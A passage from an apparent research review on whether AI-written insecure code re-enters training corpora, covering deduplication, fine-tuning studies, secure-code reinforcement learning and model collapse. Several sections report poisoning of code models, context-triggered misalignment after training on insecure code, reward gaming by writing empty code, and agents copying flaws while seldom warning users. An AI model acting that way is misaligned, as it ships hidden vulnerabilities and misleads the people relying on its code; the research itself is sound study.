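Missing fixes limit the count, as missing signatures do. Georgia Tech SSLab scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% had a fix to trace back from. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the advisories with a fix. This doesn't mean AI causes only 0.7% of vulnerabilities, because many advisories concern code that people wrote years before coding agents existed.

The flaws listed in the tracker may have little influence on later models, because an AI company that collects a project's code after the repair will normally get the repaired version.

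### From public repositories to a training corpus

Companies and researchers who build a code corpus usually start with a copy of public repositories from a certain date. They then remove files with licences they consider unsuitable, duplicate files, and files that seem low-quality. Each step can change what share of the remaining code is AI-written.

The Stack v2, released in 2024, is one of the best-documented datasets for training models on code. The BigCode research project started with GitHub repositories as they stood in September 2023, taken from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. BigCode kept files with a permissive licence, which allows reuse with few conditions, and files with no licence. Developers could ask to have their code removed. Removing duplicates reduced the collection from 67.5 to 32.1 terabytes.

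BigCode also filtered out files with extremely long lines, very little text, or a notice that a program had generated them. Such notices usually come from older tools that produce routine code, so this filter wouldn't reliably catch a file with the comment "by ChatGPT". BigCode scanned for malware too, but that targets deliberately harmful programs, not ordinary mistakes such as an item search with an SQL injection flaw.

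The Stack v2 provides limited evidence about the feedback loop because its copy of the archive dates from September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and Claude Code did not exist. It can contain autocomplete suggestions and answers that people copied from chatbots, but nothing from current coding agents. BigCode did not label which files AI had written, but the share is probably small because most of the archive is older than these tools.

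A corpus collected today could be very different. Monthly commits on GitHub rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. Commits can be tiny, and many are private, but recent code may make up a large part of the next generation of training data. Filters could raise or lower AI's share. A company that keeps only popular repositories would leave out many new projects built with AI, while one that prefers tidy code with plenty of comments might keep more AI-written code than human code.

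The leading AI companies reveal much less than BigCode. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model and its safety tests, lists the training data sources only in general terms. They included public internet data up to March 2025, data from other companies and contractors, data from users who had agreed to share it, and data Anthropic had generated itself. The card mentions removing duplicates and filtering, but does not list the repositories used or estimate how much of the code was AI-written. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The summary covers broad types of data and major sources, which isn't enough to tell whether a particular flawed file was included.

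AI-written code can also enter training data directly, without first being published on sites like GitHub. In 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that it had used an earlier model to generate training material for Qwen2.5-Coder and had kept only code that ran successfully. This check would not necessarily have removed insecure code, because a database search with an SQL injection flaw can run without errors.

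Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how much of the public repository code in a leading company's corpus is AI-written. The figures for published code are a starting point, but the share in the corpus could be much lower or higher depending on the date, sources and filters the company chooses.

### Why removing duplicates misses rewritten flaws

Companies remove duplicates from training data because repeated text wastes computing time and makes models more likely to memorise it. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing their hashes, as in the World of Code archive.

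To find files that are nearly the same, developers often break each file into overlapping sequences of a few words or symbols. They then compare files by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct sequences two files share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. Scores range from 0 for no shared sequences to 1 for identical sets of sequences. Comparing every pair of files would take too long, so a method called MinHash estimates the scores from short summaries. BigCode used sequences of five words or symbols and treated files as near-duplicates if they scored above about 0.7.

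Small changes can bring the score below that level. Suppose a short file server consists of 100 words and symbols, which make 96 overlapping sequences of five, all different. A developer copies it and renames a variable that appears in ten well-separated places. Each appearance is in five sequences, so the new name changes 50 sequences and leaves 46 the same. The two files together have 146 different sequences, so their similarity is 46/146, or about 0.32. A near-duplicate filter set at 0.7 would keep both files, even though they work the same way and have the same flaw.

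When two developers ask a model for the same file server, the answers can easily differ by this much. Each is a new version of the same insecure pattern rather than an edited copy of one file, so a duplicate filter may find little matching text. A filter with a much lower similarity threshold would catch more of them, but it would also remove many files that are similar only because they use the same framework.

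Comparing whole files can also miss duplicated snippets. Two developers might each have a model add the same ten-line database query to different files of several hundred lines. The overall similarity between the files would be low, so both copies of the query would stay in the corpus.

Removing duplicates can therefore change which flaws are most common in the training data. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 identical copies of a flawed file that a person wrote, and 50 different versions of another flaw that a model wrote. The human-written flaw is 20 times as common at first, but after duplicates are removed, there may be only one copy of it and still 50 versions of the AI-written one. Removing duplicates affects secure code in the same way, so it doesn't necessarily make the collection less secure overall. However, patterns that a model often produces can make up a larger share of the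 training data than a count of files on GitHub would suggest.

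## What models learn from insecure code, and what changes it

Repeated examples of a flaw in training data contribute to the feedback loop only if they make a model write that flaw more often. Insecure code can reach a model through its prompt, its fine-tuning examples or its pretraining corpus. Researchers have tested prompts and fine-tuning much more than pretraining, although most published code would enter the loop through pretraining.

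### Insecure code in the prompt

In *SoK*, a review of research on AI and code security that includes new experiments, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether one insecure example in the prompt leads a model to write insecure code. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, either the vulnerable or the patched version of 200 real functions, with the same instructions. The vulnerable version increased the rate of vulnerable answers by only 1.0% to 5.5%, depending on the model, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that models don't pick up vulnerabilities from the prompt and that patched examples don't help.

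Both conclusions come from comparing answers written after a vulnerable example with a control group of answers written after a patched one. No group worked without an example, so the experiment can't show whether showing a patched example is better than showing none.

The null result is also weaker than it looks. Across the six models, only the answer written after the vulnerable example had the flaw in 287 cases, and only the answer written after the patched example had it in about 187. If the example made no difference, these numbers should be roughly equal. The excess is about eight percentage points over 1,200 pairs of answers, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 5.5%. The significance test treated the two groups of answers as unrelated, although both were written after versions of the same 200 functions. A paired test would have been more likely to detect a small effect. The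 researchers also appear to have used a model to find the flaws. In a separate experiment in the paper, the six models scored only 0.61 to 0.66 out of 1 on this kind of task. Random mistakes in judging the answers would make a real difference harder to see.

One short function in a prompt is a poor substitute for a repository that a coding agent explores. The 35-point average drop that Sun and colleagues found in C and C++ projects is much better evidence about agents, because they tested the finished code with working attacks. But they chose functions that had similar code elsewhere in the same project, which they found for 253 of the 804 known flaws they searched. The 35-point drop therefore applies when an agent has a close match to follow, not to every task in a flawed project.

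In their other experiment, three agents built 96 new web back ends, either with no example, as a control, or in a project that already contained other back ends the new one didn't need. Insecure existing back ends lowered the share of new ones that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Existing back ends with unrelated types of weakness had little consistent effect, so agents seem to reuse patterns that fit the task rather than become careless in general.

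Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. Telling agents to follow the project's style made them copy both good and bad patterns more. Telling them to be careful with existing code reduced both kinds of copying in the back-end tasks, so they also benefited less from secure examples. In the C and C++ projects, a general reminder about security brought GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% when the similar code was secure, but only 68% when it was insecure. Agents also rarely warned the user. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable answers, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

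### Changing the insecure share of the training data

The direct way to test whether models learn to write insecure code from their training data is to train the same model on two versions of a dataset, one with the insecure code removed. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, did this on a small scale. They ran the scanner Bandit on 113,811 Python functions, removed the 6,965 it flagged, and trained one small model on the full set and another on the remaining functions. They then gave each model five requests. Most of the answers were unusable, including one that repeated the same two lines 54 times.

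The two models differed most clearly when asked to check whether a user exists in a database. The model trained on the full set pasted the username into the query, while the other used a placeholder, as a parameterised query does. Neither answer worked without corrections. The result is in the expected direction, but it's close to a single observation, and Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak.

In *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), Improta, Tufano and colleagues ran a far larger version of the experiment. They collected 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack and scanned them with Semgrep, which flagged problems in 219,723 (5%) and found syntax errors in another 37,253. They fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion weights, on the full set and another on the 4.16 million functions left after cleaning. Each copy then wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions.

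| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on the full set | Fine-tuned on the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a quality problem | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Total problems | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security problems (calculated from their share of the total) | about 5,150 | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| Problems solved in HumanEval, a test of basic programming | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Most of the problems were unrelated to security, and many involved code that did nothing useful or a missing pair of brackets. The total fell by 69% after cleaning, but security problems fell by only about 45%. That is still a large improvement from removing 6% of the examples, and the model's ability to write working code barely declined.

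Some of the remaining flaws probably came from pretraining, since DeepSeek-Coder had already trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that the researchers couldn't clean. The real improvement may also be smaller than 45%, because the researchers used Semgrep both to clean the training data and to check the model's output. A flaw that Semgrep can't recognise would have stayed in the data and gone uncounted in the output.

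The experiment also allows a rough estimate of the transmission factor, which is a model's emission rate for a pattern divided by the pattern's share of the relevant training examples. About 1% of the functions in the full training set had a security problem, and the model trained on them produced about nine security problems per 1,000 functions, which suggests a factor slightly below one for security problems as a whole. But the factor can vary a lot between patterns. Maintainability problems rose from about 20% of the problems in the training data to 65% in the output, mainly because the model often produced two flaws that were rare in its training examples.

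Comparing a clean set with a full set shows the effect of vulnerable training examples at only two levels. Improta and colleagues describe earlier work in which Cotroneo and colleagues varied the share of vulnerable examples in sets of fewer than 700 functions. Vulnerable output rose more than proportionally as that share increased. These datasets were artificial and made to imitate an attack, so the relationship may be different in a large corpus.

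In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), Ouyang, T and Jin fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. Performance on coding questions improved steadily as the correct share rose. The paper's abstract says that 10% to 25% incorrect data "dramatically" harms performance, but its results section calls the effect insignificant. The paper also uses the original GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, to represent 100% correct data, so it can't separate the harm done by a few bad examples from the harm done by fine-tuning itself. The study measured general code quality, not security.

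*Conditional misalignment* (2026) varied the share of insecure code in the training data and measured how often models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on insecure code can have this side effect. When the prompt set up a coding context, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were harmful after training on a mix with 20% insecure code, and 25.0% after training on a mix with 90%, so most of the effect was already present at 20%. Without the coding context, harmful answers stayed below 0.4% in every mix. If insecure coding habits follow the same pattern, diluting the bad examples may help less than expected, and a test in the wrong context could miss the problem.

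Research on deliberate poisoning gives further evidence that even a small share of the training data can do harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes work in which a handful of crafted files in the training data steered a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions. But an attacker designs such files to have an effect, so the result doesn't tell us what the same number of ordinary flaws in AI-written code would do.

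Fine-tuning can make a model's code less secure even when the training data contains no insecure code. Wu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned versions of two models on online comments. Vulnerability rates rose by 16% in relative terms after training on harmless comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones, while the code worked at least as well as before. The size of the change is uncertain, because the researchers counted some general coding warnings along with security flaws, and the test consisted of short programming exercises with little to attack. Even so, an experiment with insecure code needs a comparison model fine-tuned equally on other data, as Improta and colleagues' experiment had.

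Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for pretraining, which would train a large model from scratch with and without the insecure code in its corpus. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) also traces insecure output to public code, and the fine-tuning results support this. But fine-tuning examples come last and are all of one kind, whereas a flaw in a pretraining corpus is mixed with far more material and followed by more training.

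### Training a model to write secure code

A developer can also leave the training data unchanged and correct the model afterwards. SafeCoder (He et al., 2024), an early and influential method, fine-tunes the model on real security fixes, each of which supplies a vulnerable version of some code and a repaired one. The training makes the model more likely to produce the repaired version and penalises it for the vulnerable one. It also includes ordinary programming examples so that the model doesn't lose the ability to write working code. ProSec, a later method, uses synthetic pairs and trains the model to prefer the secure version in each.

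Fine-tuning of this kind trains the model on finished answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a separate check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. It is hard to choose a score that the model can't raise by writing useless code. An empty program, for example, has no vulnerabilities, so a reward for security alone would favour writing nothing.

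*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by combining several rewards in a method called SecCoderX. The team, which is not the one that wrote *SoK*, wrote 24,000 tasks likely to provoke 24 types of weakness and trained a second model to judge whether each answer had the weakness its task was meant to provoke. An answer earns 2 points if the judge finds it secure, 1 point for correct formatting, and 1 point if its length is close to that of the original model's answer. It loses 2 points if it is much shorter or longer. A secure answer also gets a bonus of security points × length points × (1 + s), where s is its structural similarity to the original model's answer, from 0 to 1.

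Suppose the original model's item search has an SQL injection flaw. A version that repairs the query and keeps 80% of the structure scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. Leaving the flaw in place scores 2. A correctly formatted but empty answer scores 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3. The best strategy is therefore to make a small repair to code that already worked.

Wu, Du and colleagues compared the three methods on two sets of security tasks and a general programming test. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the strongest of the three small models they trained.

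| Security training | Secure answers | Function score on the same tasks | Secure and working | General problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% | 79.9% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% | 62.1% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% | 59.5% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% | 82.7% |

SafeCoder raised the share of secure answers from 61.5% to 67.9% on one set of tasks but lowered it from 33.6% to 19.5% on the other. It did better on the older CodeLlama-7B, raising the average from 44.0% to 50.0%, though the code still worked less often. A score for security alone may therefore not show that a model has become much less useful.

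SecCoderX avoided most of that loss, but its combined score rose by only about three percentage points, which the researchers report as a roughly 10% relative improvement. The judge caught 81% of the vulnerable code in four tests, but only 59% of the code it flagged was vulnerable. A model trained against such a judge may learn to avoid code that merely looks suspicious.

Scanners and tests can supply the rewards too. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a system that rewards Python code for passing tests and subtracts points for Bandit's findings. It gives partial credit because small models rarely pass every test. Without it, nearly all the answers would score zero and the model would have almost nothing to learn from. Wu, Du and colleagues decided against scanners because they are slow, miss many types of weakness and often can't analyse an isolated function.

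Larger models can change more, at least on tasks close to their training. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt. The researchers had five models complete ten security-sensitive scenarios in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. Before they applied either method, between 40% and 90% of the answers had a weakness, depending on the model and language. They then fine-tuned four of the models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 54 secure examples per language.

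Fine-tuning worked best, with a reported average reduction of about 80%, although the wording leaves unclear whether this is relative to the untreated models or to the next-best method. All the methods removed SQL injection completely, while missing input checks were much harder to fix, and some repairs introduced new weaknesses. But the training examples were secure answers to the same ten scenarios used in testing, so the models may have learned those answers without learning to write secure code more generally. The result shows that a few dozen examples can change a model's usual output on a known task, which is useful to a company that wants to remove one specific pattern.

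Prompting takes fewer resources but is less dependable. In *Broken by Default* (2026), an instruction to follow security best practice reduced the average vulnerability rate of five models only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and made one of them slightly worse. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), Yan, Vaidya and colleagues had models list likely weaknesses before writing the code, which reduced the targeted weaknesses by 1.9 percentage points on average, but by as much as 12.4 for GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues saw a large improvement from a similar reminder, which suggests that newer models make better use of such instructions, although the tasks also differed.

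### Filtering insecure code out or keeping it with labels

The largest experiment supports filtering. After Improta and colleagues removed insecure code from the training data, their model wrote far fewer flaws and solved almost as many problems as before. Filtering also directly reduces the insecure code a model learns from, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so a company doesn't have to identify AI-written files first.

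A filter that removes insecure code from training data has the same blind spots and false alarms as the scanner it uses. If it removes nearly all the examples of a difficult task because most people get that task wrong, the model may have too few left to learn to do it reliably.

Filtering could also make a model worse at finding flaws in other people's code. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) found that several models were poor at detecting vulnerable code when asked, and suggests that a lack of specific training on such code may be one reason. Results from the judge model in SecCoderX support this. It started as Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model that caught 56% of the vulnerable code in the four tests. Training on labelled and explained examples of vulnerable and secure code raised that to 81%. It also gave many more false alarms, although the share of its warnings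 that were correct fell only from 62% to 59%. Unlabelled insecure code in a corpus doesn't teach a model to tell vulnerable code from secure code, since in pretraining a pasted query is just more text to predict.

Labels might also stop a model from learning to write flawed code by default. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested training prompts that explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour. If every insecure example follows a request for insecure code, the model can learn to write such code only on request. The paper, whose tests included a set of insecure code, reports that this can suppress the behaviour when the request is absent. The risk is that the behaviour remains and something resembling the label brings it back. The models in *Conditional misalignment* seemed well behaved until a prompt resembled their training data.

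A company can use both filtering and labelling by removing flagged code from pretraining and adding a smaller labelled set later. The labelled set doesn't have to come from public repositories. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) describes how to have models write vulnerable and secure examples from the descriptions in the CWE catalogue, though the set would still be limited to weaknesses that somebody has described. Combining the two methods is reasonable, but no experiment seems to have compared the combination with either method alone.

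### How post-training can break the link

A model that has seen both database queries with user input pasted in and queries that pass it as a parameter can write either. Pretraining makes the more common version more likely, but post-training can change which one the model chooses without removing its ability to write the other. Wu, Du and colleagues argue that models already know how to write secure code and that a suitable reward gets them to use that knowledge. Their models improved without being shown secure solutions. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested also recognised most of the flaws in their own code when they reviewed it.

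Post-training weakens the connection between the corpus and the output. Suppose a company trains each new model until fewer than 5% of its answers to a fixed test contain SQL queries with user input pasted into them. If the share of pasted queries in the corpus rises from 40% to 60%, the company may need more post-training, but the finished model could write the flaw as rarely as before. This may partly explain why SQL injection is now fairly uncommon in Veracode's tests, although AI companies publish too little about their training to confirm it.

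Post-training can also make a model's code less secure. If the reward depends only on whether code passes its tests, an item search with an SQL injection flaw can earn the full reward unless a test includes an attack. If the insecure version is shorter or easier to get working, the model may learn to write it even when most of the corpus is secure. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can also undo some of the earlier security training, as the experiment with online comments suggests.

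Post-training also doesn't protect every situation in which people use the model. Most security training presents a task by itself, while an agent works among existing files that may contain the old insecure pattern. A model trained only on isolated tasks can pass a test of isolated functions and still copy a flaw from a neighboring file. Sun and colleagues recommend that companies include many training tasks with vulnerable surrounding code, so that a model learns when to depart from a project's conventions.

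## What happens when code models train on their own output

Fine-tuning experiments such as the one by Improta and colleagues show what a model learns from one dataset. In the proposed loop, the process repeats, so a small change in one round can grow over several. Researchers have simulated this by repeatedly training models on their own output. In many of these experiments, the later models were trained on no human-written examples, so the results are evidence about the learning link under extreme conditions.

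### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) began the systematic study of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They describe two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of its training data. In late collapse, its output has little variety left and barely resembles the original data.

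The main cause is sampling error. Suppose one in 5,000 programs in a collection uses an unusual pattern, and a model learns that share perfectly. If the model then writes 5,000 new programs, on average one will use the pattern, but there is about a 37% chance that none will. If none do, and the next model trains only on those programs, it will have no examples of the pattern, and neither will later models trained the same way.

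Sampling error can raise or lower any pattern's share, but the expected share stays the same from round to round. With no fresh data, every share must eventually reach either zero or 100%. Shumailov and colleagues show that a pattern's chance of taking over completely therefore equals its original share. A pattern that starts at 1% has a 1% chance of ending up as the only one left and a 99% chance of disappearing.

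For common patterns, this can take a very long time. If a pattern starts with share *p* and each round has *N* relevant examples, the standard deviation of its share after *t* rounds is

√( *p*(1 − *p*)[1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*t*] ).

Sampling error is a bigger problem for unusual tasks than for common ones. With 5,000 relevant examples per round, a pattern that starts at 40% typically moves by about 1.5 percentage points in five rounds. If just 50 examples per round involve a database, a database pattern that starts at 40% typically moves by about 15 points.

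Real models make two other kinds of error. A model may be unable to represent its training data accurately. If the data form two separate clusters and the model can only represent one, it will produce many examples in the gap between them, where the original data had none. The training procedure can also favour some solutions over others. The next model is trained on these errors as if they were real data and adds its own, so the output drifts further from the original data.

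The way a model picks its words strongly affects how quickly it degrades when trained on its own output. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained two small language models on their own text for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. When SmolLM2 picked each word at random according to its own probabilities, its perplexity rose only from 13.4 to 14.8. When it always picked the most likely word, perplexity reached 90.2, because that method leaves out the rare choices in every round. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.3 to 58.6 even with random picks.

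In the original experiment, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on text that the previous version had written. Performance declined when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most likely sequence of words. In tests by Drayson and colleagues, beam search was almost as damaging as always choosing the most likely word. Models would probably collapse more slowly than in the original experiment if the text were generated with the more varied methods that developers normally use.

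### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the simplest simulations, each round's output replaces all the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models no longer collapsed when the data accumulated instead, so that each new model trained on the original human data plus everything the earlier models wrote.

Suppose a collection starts with 1,000 human-written programs, and a model adds 1,000 more in each of five rounds. People wrote only a sixth of the final collection, but all of their programs are still in it. If one of them has a rare security check that no model ever reproduces, the check's share falls from 0.1% to about 0.017%. Later models can still learn it in principle, although they may rarely write it. Keeping the old programs while adding new ones can therefore prevent a general collapse, but some good coding practices may still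 be lost.

New public code mostly adds to old code rather than replacing it, because old repositories mostly stay online and archives such as Software Heritage keep copies. But a company can shift its training data towards replacement by favouring recent code, and post-training data may come largely from the latest models. For example, the Qwen team used an earlier model to write training material for Qwen2.5-Coder, though this made up only part of the training data.

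Later research has mostly confirmed that keeping real data helps. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a third arrangement, in which each model trains on the original data and the output of only the previous model. This also avoids collapse if the AI-written share is small. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) summarises earlier results in which errors grow without limit when there is no real data and each round uses a fixed number of new examples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that collapse typically appears within a few generations when there isn't enough fresh real data. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes scaling research which found that training on AI output removes the rarest cases rather than making all rare cases slightly rarer.

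Developers can also change how a model learns from a mix of human-written and AI-written data. The method in *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignores words that the model already predicts with high confidence, since these are more likely to be AI-written. Models trained this way could take in more than 2.3 times as much AI-written data before collapsing. Drayson and colleagues prevented collapse in text models by giving less weight to examples that a detector judged to be AI-written. That may be harder with code, since the detectors that Horikawa and colleagues tested did little better than chance on some code when they weren't given its commit message.

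### Five rounds of self-training on code

Song, Cai and Zhao's *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* reports the most detailed experiment on code, using four open models with 1.1 billion to 7 billion weights. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs from a fixed set of prompts, an acceptance check (a gate) selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those 5,000.

The study compared five settings. One had no gate. Two had an external gate, a check that doesn't depend on the model being trained. The first external gate accepted any program that compiled as Python, and the second rejected very short or repetitive programs. The last two settings used a self-gate, in which the model wrote 20,000 programs and the quarter it scored highest were kept. One self-gate gave higher scores to programs with low perplexity, meaning the model found them more predictable. The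 other gave higher scores to programs for which the model assigned a much higher probability to the label "good" than to "bad".

The main test was HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough checks. The table gives the percentage of its 164 problems that each model solved before the first round and after the fifth.

| Model | Start | No gate | Compile check | Length and repetition rules | Perplexity self-gate | Good/bad self-gate |
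|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |

Every model ended below its starting score in every setting, both here and on MBPP+, another test of basic programming. Qwen2.5-Coder had the best starting score and lost the most. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, it fell from 23.8% to zero with no gate and to below 1% in every other setting. This loss of difficult skills is consistent with models forgetting rare cases first, although fine-tuning on simple programs could have the same effect.

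The compile check made programs more likely to run, but not by as much as the headline figures suggest. In samples of 500 programs, Song and colleagues counted 89.4% as passing from a model with the compile check after ten rounds, compared with 34.6% from a model with no check after five. Those figures include programs that stopped because a package was missing. Only 11.4% and 4.0%, respectively, ran without any error.

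AI-written training data may not have caused the whole decline. Without a gate, most of the drop in HumanEval+ scores came in the first round for three of the four models, before errors had much chance to build up. Fine-tuning a model for 3,000 steps on only 5,000 programs might damage it even if people had written all of them. The researchers had no comparison group trained the same way on human code, so they can't separate the two causes.

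The researchers also tested whether a little fresh data would help. Without a gate to check whether programs ran, a model kept 36% of its starting score after five rounds. With the gate it kept 25%, and with the gate plus 5% fresh, verified programs it kept 18%. This is weak evidence against the value of real data, since 5% was only 250 programs a round, but it does show that a small amount doesn't reliably prevent the decline.

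### When a gate makes no difference

A gate changes the mix of programs that a model trains on. For a given task, let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the model writes program *c*, and *r*(*c*) the probability that the gate accepts it. In the equation that Song and colleagues use, the program's share of the accepted training data is

*q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*) × *r*(*c*) / *Z*.

Here *Z* is the overall acceptance rate, the sum of *p*(*c*) × *r*(*c*) over every program *c* the model might write. Suppose 40% of the item searches a model writes paste the visitor's text into the database command, and the other 60% use a parameterised query. A security scanner accepts a quarter of the pasted versions and all of the parameterised ones. The weights are 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so pasted versions make up 0.1/0.7, or about 14%, of the training data, down from 40% of the model's output.

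Now suppose that the gate accepts everything the model is likely to write with the same probability, *κ*.

1. Each program's weight changes from *p*(*c*) to *κ* × *p*(*c*).
2. The original probabilities add up to 1, so the new weights add up to *κ*, and *Z* = *κ*.
3. Dividing by *Z* gives *q*(*c*) = *κ* × *p*(*c*) / *κ* = *p*(*c*).

The accepted programs have exactly the same mix as the model's unfiltered output, so the gate has no effect on what the next model learns, whether *κ* is 100% or 25%. A lower *κ* only means that the model has to write more programs to fill the quota.

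Song and colleagues use this proof to explain how a self-gate can fail. As a model's output narrows, the model may give all of it the same high score and so approve everything. They call the good/bad self-gate the clearest case because its scores rose while the code became less correct.

But the proof applies to external gates too. By the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, the gate, a compile check, was rejecting only about one in ten of the model's programs. An external gate may never have any effect on some flaws. A program with a pasted database query compiles as easily as one with a parameterised query. If the two versions are otherwise alike, a compile check can't change their relative shares, however many programs it rejects for other reasons.

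A self-gate can also do worse than no gate. The two in this experiment always kept the top-scoring quarter of programs, so they still selected some programs over others, possibly for reasons unrelated to quality. The perplexity self-gate keeps the programs that are most predictable to the model. If the insecure solution to a task is the most predictable one, the gate will make the flaw more common in the training data.

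### Whether external gates work better

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external checks, but their scores don't clearly support this. On HumanEval+, the good/bad self-gate scored highest for three of the four models, and the compile check scored highest for the fourth, Code Llama. On MBPP+, using no gate scored highest for two models, and an external gate scored highest for the other two.

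The experiment is probably too noisy to rank the gates. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 16 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems (9.8%) with the compile check and 20 (12.2%) with the self-gate, and both figures come from a single training run. Song and colleagues report using 200 answers per problem, but every HumanEval+ score corresponds to a whole number of problems, which suggests they used only one answer per problem.

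The ranking was also quite different one round earlier. After the fourth round, an external gate did best for two models, no gate for one, and a self-gate for one. Qwen2.5-Coder still solved 12.8% of the problems with no gate, compared with 8.5% with the good/bad self-gate, but its no-gate score fell to 4.3% in the next round. If the experiment had stopped after four rounds, the self-gates would have looked much worse.

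Results were just as erratic when Song and colleagues randomly reversed some of an external gate's decisions. With 5% of decisions reversed, the model kept only 4% of its starting score on HumanEval, compared with 23% for the normal gate. With 20% reversed, it kept 26%. A gate that makes more mistakes shouldn't produce a better model, so differences of this size may well be due to chance.

Other experiments suggest that a gate's accuracy matters more than who operates it. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights to write complete video games. Their external gate accepted a game only if it launched without errors. For types of game the model had not trained on, the share that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2% over three rounds. When the researchers repeated the first round with a more lenient check, the model didn't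 improve. That check had accepted 887 of 888 games, although only 73 launched cleanly. The proof predicts this result for a gate that accepts everything equally, as this check nearly did.

Zhou and colleagues also kept 111 reference projects in the training data and restarted from the original model each round. Song and colleagues kept fine-tuning the latest model, mostly on its own output alone. These differences may explain why one group's model improved and the other's got worse, even though both groups used external gates.

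In a second experiment, on programming problems, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of accepted programs that were correct. The model gained 7.4 percentage points when all of them were correct and 3.6 when half were. Discarding three-quarters of the correct programs made almost no difference, as long as enough remained to fill the quota. This suggests that a strict security scanner with many false alarms may be a better filter than a lenient one, although Zhou and colleagues did not test for vulnerabilities in this experiment.

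A model can filter its own output accurately enough to improve by training on it, at least for one round. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, found that Qwen3-4B got worse at programming after training on its own unfiltered solutions. They then had the model check each solution in three ways, five times each, and kept only those that passed every check. After training on these, its scores rose from 45.1% to 49.0% on one set of problems and from 37.5% to 41.9% on another.

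Code models have improved even when trained on their own output with no check for correctness. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-Instruct once on about 10,000 of its own solutions. They removed only empty answers and single-line stubs, yet the model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. All six models they tested improved.

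Zhang and colleagues think this worked because they excluded the model's least likely choices when generating the solutions. At many points in a program, only one continuation is correct and the unlikely alternatives are mistakes. Training on the solutions made those mistakes rarer, while the model could still choose between approaches where several would work. Collapse also begins with the loss of rare cases, but whether that loss is harmful depends on which cases disappear. One round of training isn't enough to show whether the improvement would last.

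### Whether the code would become less secure

None of these experiments counted vulnerabilities. The closest thing to a security study is a test in Evertz, Risse and colleagues' *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of common mistakes in security research on language models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B on 50,000 Python samples and had it write a new dataset of the same size. They repeated this for ten generations, training each model only on the previous one's output.

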